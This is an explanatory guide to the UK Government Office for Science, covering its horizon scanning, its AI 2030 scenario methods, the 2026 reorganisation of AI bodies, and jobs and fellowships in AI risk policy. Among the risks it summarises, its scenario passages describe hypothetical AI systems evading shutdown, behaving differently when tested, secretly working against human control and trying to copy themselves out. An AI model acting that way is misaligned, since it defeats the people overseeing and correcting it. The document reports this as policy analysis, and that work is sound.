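# The UK Government Office for Science and Horizon Scanning as a Route into AI Risk Policy

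## What the Government Office for Science is and where it stands in government

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) is the part of the UK civil service that supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who gives independent scientific advice to the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The post dates from 1966, when Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. Professor Dame Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist who studies how infections spread, has held the post since April 2023. She was still in post in autumn 2026, and the government had not announced a successor by early December.

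AI is only one of the subjects that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) works on. GO-Science wrote *Future Risks of Frontier AI* for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and in June 2026 it published a set of AI scenarios for 2030. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.) The priorities on its *About us* page range from national security and resilience to building a more scientific civil service, and the page gives climate change mitigation and engineering biology as examples of key future issues. In early December 2026, two of the six items at the top of its home page concerned climate adaptation, one concerned supply chains and none concerned AI.

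The office describes itself as "operationally independent" but also, for administrative purposes, as part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). According to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, the GCSA reports to the Prime Minister and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. BIST's ministers are not in that reporting line, so their department houses the office but does not control its advice.

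But that independence has no legal basis. Unlike the chief medical officer's role, the GCSA's is not in statute, and no legislation defines its scope, so a prime minister could reduce the role without going to Parliament.

The arrangement has so far survived changes of department. GO-Science was in the old business department until 2023, then in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and has been in BIST since July 2026. The Government Office for Science home page in June 2026 had the same mission statement, word for word, as the December version, and only the name of the department had changed.

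### Futures, foresight and horizon scanning

The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* page separately defines three terms that outsiders tend to use interchangeably. Futures is the general name for systematic ways of thinking about what may happen. Foresight means applying futures methods, and is also the brand name of the office's long-running series of projects on big issues that cut across departments. Horizon scanning is one futures method, a systematic search for possible threats, emerging issues and opportunities.

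A team that searches recent work on AI agents for early signs of trouble is doing horizon scanning. If it then describes several ways 2030 might look and asks how a planned policy would fare in each, it is using scenarios. The whole exercise is called foresight, and its purpose is to explore several possible futures without relying on any one of them.

### How advice travels

The GCSA advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet directly, both on request and unprompted. Much of this advice draws on other experts rather than the GCSA's own opinion. Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". GO-Science officials support this work by convening experts at short notice, pulling the evidence together and identifying gaps in it.

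Advice also passes between departments. Most ministries have a departmental Chief Scientific Adviser (CSA), as do the three devolved governments and bodies such as the Met Office and the Food Standards Agency. Some CSAs are on secondment from universities, such as Sir John Edmunds at the FCDO, the foreign ministry, who is an infectious disease modeller from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The GCSA coordinates the network and helps recruit its members, set their objectives and manage their performance. The CSAs meet every week to compare problems, so a concern about AI raised in one department can reach another without going through No 10. The network also contributes to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the emergencies it plans for, and to the classified version.

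The Council for Science and Technology is a more formal channel. It is an independent board that advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet; the GCSA co-chairs it and GO-Science supports it. Its advice comes as letters, and they can be blunt. One from the summer of 2026 concerned the chemicals industry. Business Quarter's *Science advisers call for UK chemicals roadmap* (2026) reported that the Council wanted a dedicated minister and a long-term plan for the sector, and Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026) quoted its complaint that responsibilities were "fragmented across departmental agendas". The letter was dated 30 July and the public saw it on 25 August, so anyone judging the Council's influence from outside is working some weeks behind. (The Council advised on AI in 2026 as well.)

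In an emergency, the GCSA advises government through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the GCSA co-chairs with the chief medical officer. SAGE gives COBR, the government's crisis committee, a single coordinated source of scientific advice. Its membership changes with the crisis. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, the GCSA had to rely on a smaller group of experts who held security clearance, and a serious AI incident might well require the same. The GCSA can also call a precautionary SAGE meeting about an emerging risk before COBR has met. GO-Science keeps a reserve of its own staff for these occasions, so somebody hired to work on AI could spend a month on a flood or an epidemic.

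### The teams that touch AI

In May 2026, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advertised for a *Senior AI Projects Lead* in its Technology Insights, Futures and Foresight (TIFF) unit. TIFF combines two rather different functions.

Technology and Science Insights is the more quantitative of them. Its analysts, data scientists and economists scan for new technologies and compare the UK's scientific strengths with those of other countries, using data such as academic publication records and patents, according to a GO-Science job description reposted on DataYoshi. The function is building a web application, GOSInsights, that will give other civil servants access to this analysis. TIFF's Emerging Technologies Team also takes on policy questions from elsewhere in government. UKRI (2025), the national research funder, advertised a fellowship on the team for a researcher to advise on how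 new technologies could serve the government's Safer Streets Mission.

Futures and Foresight runs the Foresight projects, but much of its effort goes into supporting other people's thinking. It trains civil servants, holds a monthly introductory session and convenes a Government Futures Network every quarter. It sometimes gives more in-depth help to priority government projects. Outside suppliers do part of the work. A Contracts Finder (2026) notice records a contract worth up to £30,000 that GO-Science awarded directly in January 2026 under a purchasing framework for futures services.

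The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, has a separate team with a very similar job, the Foresight team of the Joint Data and Analysis Centre (JDAC). JDAC grew out of the Covid Taskforce. When the Institute for Government's *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* was published in 2024, JDAC had roughly 100 people and an annual budget of about £10 million, and it led futures work across Whitehall jointly with GO-Science. The head of the Foresight team has also built scenarios about AI, in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, and the team was already in the Cabinet Office when AI policy arrived there.

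### The reorganisation of July 2026

Until that month, GO-Science shared a department with most of the officials who worked on AI. DSIT, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023, housed the AI policy teams and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests and researches advanced AI systems. Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up the department in a few days.

On 20 July Lord Vallance resigned as science minister. He had been McLean's predecessor as GCSA, from 2018 to 2023. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) gave his reasons as personal and noted rumours that his department was about to go. Two days later the government published its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, which divided DSIT's work among other departments:

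- Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became BIST.
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.
- AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

The fact sheet has no line on GO-Science, which followed science into BIST.

The government also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. The AI Taskforce, launched on 24 July, is part of the OPMC. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the Taskforce's purpose as "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". Vallance became its chair four days after leaving his previous job and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan,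 the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The same announcement placed AISI in the OPMC, whereas the fact sheet had placed it in the Cabinet Office, but the two overlap so much that the difference matters little.

Civil Service World reported in August that Ollie Ilott was the senior official in charge of the AI Taskforce (*Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Ilott was a founding director of AISI and had run AI policy at DSIT, so the experience moved with the function. In September, Jade Leung gave up the full-time post of Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

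The government justified all this by arguing that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and should sit wherever it can do most good. Its model for AI was the pandemic-era Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit clearly accountable to the Prime Minister.

The Institute for Government thought breaking up DSIT was a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop conceded that the department had struggled for influence at first, but argued that it had just got through the difficulties of being set up and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own AI incubator. A place at the centre of government doesn't guarantee results either, since the Digital Service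 struggled to transform anything when it was in the Cabinet Office. Dunlop added that reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

Dunlop's case is strongest on the adoption of AI in public services, where the work does span several departments. It is weaker on frontier risk, which depends more on a few specialists getting a prime minister's attention. Either way, GO-Science has lost out, because its AI staff no longer share a department with the people who test models and the people who write AI policy.

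### Who advises, who tests and who decides

By December 2026 the work on AI risk was spread roughly as follows.

| Body | Where it sits | Part in AI risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | BIST, for administration only | Scientific evidence and long-term scenarios for the Prime Minister, Cabinet and departments |
| JDAC Foresight team | Cabinet Office | Foresight on issues that cross departments |
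| AISI | OPMC | Tests frontier models, analyses risk, briefs the Prime Minister |
| AI Taskforce | OPMC | Directs and carries out AI strategy |
| AI minister | Cabinet Office | Leads the Taskforce, speaks for AI policy in Cabinet |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Chaired by the Prime Minister | New forum for ministers on AI, announced 30 November |

AISI is clearly responsible for the testing. Its scientists were evaluating the newest generation of models in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which is similar to what SAGE does for other emergencies.

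The Government Office for Science shares the work of advising on AI risk with the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does more than run tests. A spring 2026 job advert for *Head of AISI Insights* put the post-holder in charge of an AI Risk Matrix intended for use across Whitehall, along with teams for risk analysis and "situational awareness". Much of that work could be described as horizon scanning.

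AISI's advice visibly influenced Burnham in late November. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, including a warning that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come from AISI, from conversations with the leading AI companies and from other leaders. The same day he announced the new Cabinet committee and called for international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

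McLean may still have been involved, since a GCSA's advice to a prime minister is often private and Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. But on this urgent question about the newest models, the letter Burnham chose to read out came from AISI. GO-Science has a clearer role in longer-term questions, such as how AI might affect several departments at once by 2030 and which of today's policies would still work.

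## How the office scans the horizon and builds AI scenarios

By 2021 GO-Science had been scanning for emerging technologies for more than 25 years, according to its *Building our vision for government technology scanning* (2021). It built its first set of AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for the Bletchley summit, and a second set in 2026.

### From signals to a briefing

The Government Office for Science publishes its horizon scanning method in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual of 12 futures techniques. The method has five steps, which a team with no experience can follow.

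First, the team agrees a scoping question, because scanners easily stray from the topic. For example, a policy team might ask how AI agents could affect the security of public services by 2035. The team then recruits scanners, no more than ten to begin with, from different backgrounds and perhaps from outside government. Next, they agree where to look. GO-Science suggests other organisations' scans, academic and trade journals, newspapers from around the world, interviews with experts, and the blogs and social media posts of leading researchers, including those who don't write in English.

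Each scanner then writes roughly one page a week. The page describes a single development, how it relates to the policy and why the scanner thinks it matters. It also links to the original source and gives a first guess at timescale and importance. Ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. Scanners should include things that look irrelevant, since the aim is to find out what the team doesn't already know.

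The project team sorts the pages under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, or under themes that emerge from the pages. Counting the pages under each heading shows whether the scan is lopsided. This is a risk with AI because technical people will find plenty of new model results but could easily miss, for example, an insurer that has stopped covering damage by AI agents.

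The fourth step is to judge importance. The scanners meet for half a day and place each trend, risk or possible event on a grid of likelihood against impact, using judgement rather than calculation. Finally, the team writes a report on what is changing and how policy might need to change. GO-Science recommends deciding before the scan starts how to use the findings, and involving decision-makers throughout instead of handing them a report at the end.

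GO-Science's emerging technologies team runs scanning as a permanent service. It combines desk research with information from other departments and from experts in universities and industry, according to the office's *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025). The office's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes how language-processing software has helped by reading large amounts of text and flagging phrases for human scanners to follow up. The team also noticed that departments were using different names for the same technologies, which made it hard to work together, so it worked with over 150 experts to build a taxonomy that defines more than 350 technologies in eight families.

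When an area looks important, the office can write a rapid technology assessment. Its *Building a shared understanding of emerging technologies* (2023) describes these assessments as accessible introductions for policymakers, and *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), an article it wrote for the industry body techUK, explains how they work. After generative AI took off, the office consulted over 40 experts on what it meant for robots, and analysed publications, patents and private investment. It concluded that AI could make robots much more adaptable and that UK robotics research was highly influential, but that the benefits depended on industry adopting the robots.

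This work is meant to give early warning of "technology surprise", the office's term for a disruptive and unexpected development. In the same article, GO-Science accepted that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was a reasonable example, even though the office had been scanning for a quarter of a century. Specialists already knew about large language models. The bigger surprise was how quickly the public took one up, and scanning is less good at predicting demand for technologies than at finding them.

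### The paper for the Bletchley summit

A few months after ChatGPT's release, GO-Science began work on what became *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). Between April and September 2023 it did desk research and consulted over 50 experts, "often with unreasonable deadlines". They included Geoffrey Hinton, senior people at Google DeepMind, ethicists and engineers. Officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, also contributed. The government published the paper on 25 October as an annex to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. Neither paper was a statement of government policy.

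The paper's account of what AI can do is now out of date. In 2023 the best models regularly made errors and could not check their own work. AutoGPT, an early attempt at an autonomous agent, frequently got stuck in a loop, and GO-Science expected that building agents that could do much more would take substantial research. By 2026 GO-Science was describing AI systems that already worked with a high degree of autonomy.

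The paper's reasoning about risk has lasted better. GO-Science organised the paper around capabilities and the harm they might do, rather than around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Its experts' estimates for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and many of those who thought it was imminent had a commercial interest in it. A model might also be dangerous because of a few particular abilities, even if it lagged behind people in everything else.

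On existential risk, GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned (pursuing goals its operators did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely. An AI system would need some control over weapons, financial systems or something equally consequential, and would then have to defeat the measures meant to stop it. GO-Science described three routes to catastrophe:

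- A misaligned system avoids correction or shutdown.
- One company's model comes to run many critical systems, which then fail.
- People hand over control bit by bit until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't fully understand.

The paper also lists abilities that would make such outcomes more likely, including self-improvement, evading shutdown and behaving differently when tested. At the time, there were no agreed ways to measure any of them.

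"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a low standard. It was enough to justify further work, but not enough for a minister to judge how worried to be.

### How 32 futures became five

The paper summarised five scenarios for 2030, which the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes in full. More than 70 experts contributed to the two documents.

GO-Science used desk research and workshops to identify 27 factors that were both important and uncertain. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, these were gradual improvement under human oversight and an early AGI that could set its own goals.

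Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science checked each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. This technique, called morphological analysis, saves work because each of the 40 pairs of outcomes that fails the check rules out eight combinations at once. For example, if the experts decided that low capability could not go with very high use, they would remove every future with both, whatever it contained on safety, access or geopolitics.

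Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the final five. GO-Science then wrote a narrative for each and replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5. The five scenarios were *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, *AI 'Wild West'*, *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* and *AI Disappoints*.

The vote is the least rigorous part of the method. It eliminated eight futures that had passed the consistency checks. GO-Science wanted a set that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so a likely but dull future could be dropped in favour of a more exciting one.

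GO-Science also left new UK policy out of all five scenarios, because officials could not use a scenario that already contained a government response to compare responses of their own. As a result, every scenario is grim in some way, and none describes a future anyone should expect. GO-Science acknowledged that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

The summit deadline also weakened the work somewhat. GO-Science admitted that it had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly and might have missed evidence or perspectives, and that its public engagement was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The October paper promised the full report "shortly", and the report is dated January 2024. But the government did not publish it until 28 April 2025, almost 18 months after the summit, and until then most outsiders had only the summaries.

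### The 2026 scenarios

The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026. GO-Science made it with AISI and DSIT, which the government broke up a month later. The acknowledgements list a project team of nine, though officials from 13 departments and other bodies took part in workshops. Outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and researchers from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two organisations that study AI risk.

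The team kept the 2023 uncertainties with some adjustments. It separated labour displacement from adoption because reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI is different from how it affects jobs. That made six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. The scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. A high security score means that AI systems behave as intended and misuse does less harm.

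| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

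In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Open Frontier, though, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the proprietary ones, and attackers generally have the advantage. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay in charge of most tasks and the economy booms in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy companies replace staff on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system is secretly working against human control.

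The only scenario in the table with a capability score above 3 has the worst possible score for security. In 2023, *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* combined top capability with a 4 for safety, although its evaluators had doubts. GO-Science merged it with *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, so officials can no longer test a policy in a world where AI is far better than human experts and also reasonably well behaved. Such a world would still have serious problems, such as who controls the systems.

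GO-Science's main warning is stronger than it was in 2023. It found that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It also said that cyberattacks, misuse of scientific knowledge, loss of control or dependence on AI could each cause significant harm without dramatic gains in capability. The 2026 summary has no equivalent of the 2023 summary's line that many experts found existential risk highly unlikely.

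The scenarios exclude UK government intervention by design, so they can't show how much difference it would make. The warning about what could happen "without government intervention" depends on the evidence and expert judgement behind the scenarios, and GO-Science did not compare worlds with and without a policy. The exclusion is also incomplete, because in the Augmented Growth scenario the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed shared safety standards with other allies.

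### A stress test, worked through

GO-Science recommends three uses for the scenarios. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards from it, test how a plan would cope with a sudden shock, or stress-test a policy. In a stress test, they consider the policy in each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now.

Suppose, in an example that does not come from GO-Science, that ministers propose requiring any developer offering a frontier model in the UK to report serious AI incidents to the government within three days. Three of the five scenarios are enough to show where this requirement fails.

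In the Slow Burn scenario, the reporting duty mostly works. AI agents sometimes delete emails or documents, and attackers sometimes hijack them, but the damage is limited. Many developers are established businesses that want to keep their customers, so they would probably comply. The reporting threshold is hard to set. If it stays high, the government hears very little for years and somebody proposes abolishing the duty to save money. If officials lower it, they receive a large number of reports about lost documents.

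A duty on developers to report incidents would be much harder to apply in Open Frontier. In this scenario, Chinese companies are the leading suppliers outside the US and Europe, and Western regulation has little influence over their systems. Even a cooperative developer may not know about an incident if a British firm has downloaded the model, altered it and run it on its own machines. The duty would therefore have to cover the businesses that run the models. It would also have to cover victims, because criminals won't report their own attacks.

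In Take-Off, a developer could obey the law fully and still report nothing important. The leading system hides its goals, incidents "appear isolated or spurious", and fixes seem to work. People raise concerns, but these change nothing because of the race with China. The developer is also in a partnership with the US government, which might ignore a British request. The clearest warning in the scenario, that the system may have tried to copy itself to an outside server, comes from a leaked memo. To be useful here, the policy would need reports of behaviour that is merely odd, a team that compares them across companies, protection for whistleblowers and independent access to the models, and it would still depend on American consent.

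So the duty as first drafted works best in the scenario where incidents matter least. Reports from the businesses that run AI, and a central team to compare them, would help in all three scenarios, so they are the natural additions. Independent access is a more burdensome requirement and would help mainly in Take-Off.

GO-Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the scenarios don't show how much effort ministers should put into preparing for each one. In the 2023 paper, the UK government argued that quantitative forecasts depend on assumptions about the future, can draw on narrow pools of expertise and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. In 2026, GO-Science added that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one to another,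 so it's hard to see what five probabilities adding up to 100% would mean.

Those are good reasons not to assign a probability to Take-Off, but less convincing reasons to avoid probabilities altogether. GO-Science could ask forecasters about narrower events, such as whether AI agents will complete month-long software projects by 2028, and people already judge likelihood on a grid as part of its horizon scanning method. Users of the scenarios make these judgements anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was probably sensible, but it amounts to judging a slowdown unlikely, and the department had no estimate from GO-Science on which to base that judgement.

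### How quickly the scenarios age

GO-Science warned in its first scenarios report that parts of it might soon be out of date. The second report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, has the same problem, most clearly in its evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that AI can complete about half the time. GO-Science cited an increase from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. But an annex to the report gives a doubling time of about seven months, from research published in 2025, so some of the evidence was already out of date when the report came out.

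Twelve hours is already a day and a half of skilled work. If the task length kept doubling every three months, it would reach 96 hours by November 2026. That is an extrapolation, but GO-Science noted early signs that AI could move on to tasks lasting weeks.

The lowest AI capability level that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030 looks too low, at least for software. In its slowest trajectory, which underlies the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Progress in both scenarios slows only after 2028, but at the recent pace, AI would succeed at such tasks about half the time well before 2028.

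GO-Science had already explained that it wrote about outcomes in 2030, such as which tasks people would still do better than AI, because details about particular models would date too fast. It also cautioned that METR's figures cover structured work with checkable answers and do not measure messier jobs or how quickly organisations adopt AI. This is a fair defence of the sections on adoption, jobs and global cooperation, which depend on much more than how well AI writes software. It is a weaker defence of the capability section of Slow Burn, which anyone running a workshop should first check against the latest measurements.

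## Which posts exist and how to get one

In early December 2026, no route into GO-Science suited to an AI specialist was clearly open. The main fellowships had closed for the year, and GO-Science had advertised its most relevant AI job in May. Several of these routes should reopen in 2027.

| Route | Whom it suits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science jobs | AI researchers who can explain things and run projects; civil servants who know AI | May's AI post closed; no later AI advert has surfaced |
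| Jobs in CSA offices | Graduates at the junior grades; people with futures experience higher up | Irregular; the two foresight posts of May closed that month |
| UKRI policy fellowships | Postdocs and mid-career academics | Closed 10 September; next round expected in 2027 |
| DSIT Fellowship | Established experts with an employer willing to lend them | Closed 6 May; future uncertain |
| Science and Engineering Fast Stream | Graduates happy to move between postings | Continuing, usually with an autumn deadline |
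| Royal Society Pairing Scheme | Researchers who want a first look at policy | Continuing; the Royal Society sets the dates |

Civil service adverts disappear when they close, so GO-Science may have advertised AI jobs since July without leaving a record. One advert from after the reorganisation survives, for an *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor* at the former DSIT. The department told candidates that recruitment was continuing as usual but that the job would end up in one of the new departments. The job involves helping AI companies grow and has little to do with risk, but the pay and most of the selection process are the same as for GO-Science's post in May. Applicants to GO-Science under BIST can therefore probably expect something similar for now.

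### Grades and pay

A newcomer with a degree will mostly encounter five civil service grades, which are, from lowest to highest, Executive Officer (EO), Higher Executive Officer (HEO), Senior Executive Officer (SEO), Grade 7 and Grade 6. The Senior Civil Service is above them. Each department sets its own pay, so the same grade can pay several thousand pounds more in one department than in another.

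The range of advertised posts includes the Department for Business and Trade's *Science Briefing and Business Support Officer, Chief Scientific Adviser's Office*, and the Ministry of Justice's *Foresight Researcher* and *Innovation Strategist (Foresight)* (2026).

| Grade | Work in the advert | Pay, including London rates |
|---|---|---|
| HEO | Briefing and support in a CSA's private office | £34,254 to £39,994 |
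| SEO | Foresight research, as maternity cover | £41,463 to £52,040 |
| Grade 7 | Leading foresight work across a department | £58,511 to £70,725 |

GO-Science recruits at all three grades. In 2021 it sought HEO analysts and an SEO to lead on capability and delivery, according to Government Science and Engineering's *GSE Opportunities Government Office for Science GO-Science roles x5* (2021). Government Science and Engineering's *Senior Project Leader, Government Office for Science* (2024) describes a Grade 7 who ran Foresight projects with two HEOs and an intern. A recent graduate would therefore normally aim for HEO, and a researcher who has run projects for a few years would aim for SEO. An outside candidate can get a Grade 7 post but needs convincing evidence of leadership.

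Job titles are a poor guide to which posts involve AI risk. In February 2026 GO-Science advertised for an *AI & Digital Transformation Manager* (Government Office for Science, 2026) at £67,250. The post would not suit someone who wants to work on AI risk, because it consists of getting AI tools into the office's own work. It required experience of organisation-wide change programmes and expert skill in running digital services.

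### Working for a departmental CSA

CSA offices offer more variety than GO-Science, and sometimes more senior foresight work. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Justice was hiring two permanent Innovation Strategists to scan for new developments, build scenarios, stress-test policies and connect the results to spending reviews and risk planning. They would work in the ministry's Science Office under its CSA, Hugh Stickland.

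These posts required more than a machine-learning background and a general interest in the future. The Ministry of Justice wanted strong expertise in futures thinking or a related field, such as systems thinking or service design, and experience of turning it into pilots or other tangible results. For anyone without that background, a junior science post is more realistic. Government Science and Engineering's *Science and Project Adviser SEO and Science and Project Officer HEO* (2023) advertised two such posts in the energy department's CSA office, covering AI, quantum technology and engineering biology.

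Another option is to work in a private office, the small team that organises a senior person's work. The business department has recruited for its CSA's private office at both HEO and Grade 7. The Grade 7 post, described in Government Science and Engineering's *Grade 7 Senior Private Secretary to the Chief Scientific Adviser* (2024), involved running the office day to day. A private secretary sees much of how advice reaches ministers but does little analysis.

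CSA posts go to established scientists. A CSA has to be able to tell a minister that the evidence doesn't support a favoured policy, and to get answers from leading researchers in an emergency. Both depend on a reputation that takes decades to build. DSIT (2023) sent out the candidate pack for its own CSA post through an executive search firm. The government's page *We're hiring* lists CSA vacancies alongside seats on expert committees. The page is also useful to people who aren't senior enough to be a CSA, because a new CSA may want new staff.

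### Fellowships

Fellows keep their existing employer and work in government for a while. This suits academics who aren't ready to resign, and can also suit foreign researchers whom the civil service nationality rules would exclude.

UKRI's policy fellowships last 18 months. Fellows spend three months planning the project at two days a week, twelve months with the host at three to five days a week, and three months back at their university spreading the results. They need a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and a UK research organisation has to employ them throughout. UKRI pays 80% of the full cost, and the university pays the rest.

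The 2026 round opened on 9 June and closed on 10 September, according to UKRI's *Sector transition* (2026). GO-Science hosted one of the 50 positions, but it was unsuitable for most AI researchers because UKRI's *GO-Science misinformation in emergencies fellowship* (2026) called for a track record in social science or humanities research. The closest match to AI risk was a position at the UK Health Security Agency on attacks that use advanced AI, described in UKRI's *UKHSA cyber security fellowship* (2026).

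The previous year, 2025, had better GO-Science positions. One was the Safer Streets fellowship on the Emerging Technologies Team. UKRI wanted an academic record in engineering or the physical sciences and listed AI among the relevant subjects. Experience of horizon scanning was desirable but not essential. The other was UKRI's *GO-Science behavioural science and sociotechnical futures fellowship* (2025), on the Foresight Projects team. So the subject matters more than the host, and the subject changes every year.

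There is less competition than many academics are used to. UKRI (2026) told prospective applicants that the 2025 round drew about six applicants per position on average, and up to 16 for the most popular. Each person may submit only one application but can name two alternative positions in case those stay unfilled. UKRI expects to run a round every year of the current spending review period. It has no rule about years since the PhD but advises recent graduates to consider whether their track record is competitive yet. It also runs separate policy internships for the PhD students it funds.

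The DSIT Fellowship had the placement closest to this guide's subject. Its 2026/27 cohort had 33 placements, ten of them at GO-Science, including a Futures & Foresight Expert and a Frontier AI Fellow. According to DSIT's brochure, the Frontier AI Fellow would help GO-Science form a view on where AI is heading and support its contribution to AISI-led work on risk and resilience. An earlier fellow, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, joined a government AI risk team that later moved into AISI, and worked on methods for quantifying harm from AI.

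Few newcomers could have applied. DSIT wanted mid- to late-career professionals who were on an employer's payroll and had a direct affiliation, for example as a fellow or award-holder, with one of nine bodies, including the Royal Society, the British Computer Society and techUK. Applicants wrote a suitability statement of up to 300 words and then had a conversation with the host team. The placements were part-time, lasted 12 months and began in autumn 2026. The department that ran the scheme no longer exists, so a fifth cohort can't be relied on.

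### The Fast Stream and shorter exchanges

The GCSA heads the Government Science and Engineering (GSE) profession, which has about 10,000 scientists and engineers across government. The profession's new strategy (Government Science and Engineering, 2026) covers several more routes.

The best known is the Science and Engineering Fast Stream, a development scheme that moves graduates through a series of postings. The profession's target for 2028 is for at least 70% of participants to finish the scheme or get a Grade 7 job before it ends. Reaching Grade 7 that soon is fast promotion for somebody who starts with no government experience. But a fast streamer could easily spend a posting on flood defences or vaccines and never reach an AI team. Applications usually open and close in the autumn.

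The Royal Society Pairing Scheme matches researchers with policymakers so that each can see how the other works. Eunice Wong, a research adviser at the product safety regulator, took part in 2024 and spent a day at the Royal Society with a scientist from the UK Dementia Research Institute. The scheme is a low-commitment way for a researcher to find out whether government work appeals, though it won't get anyone a job by itself. STEM Futures arranges mentoring, shadowing and longer secondments between government and partner organisations.

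Experienced engineers may soon have a better option. Government Science and Engineering plans to pilot a mid-career recruitment scheme by 2027, with placements in five departments. The profession met 62% of the objectives in its previous strategy, so the pilot may well be late. But the profession does have reason to recruit, since only 8.3% of science and engineering roles in government are in information and computing sciences.

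### One real job, the Senior AI Projects Lead

In May 2026 the Government Office for Science was recruiting a Senior AI Projects Lead for its AI and Tech Engagement team, which brings outside experts into government. The lead would follow developments in AI and explain what they mean for policy, run projects for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) from start to finish, and bring together leading thinkers from government, universities, industry and international institutions. They would also prepare the GCSA for senior meetings and support her in them, manage staff, and help the office use AI in its own work.

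The job advert covered AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and one stated purpose was to "accelerate responsible AI adoption across government". A candidate who cared only about catastrophic risk might have found half the work a distraction.

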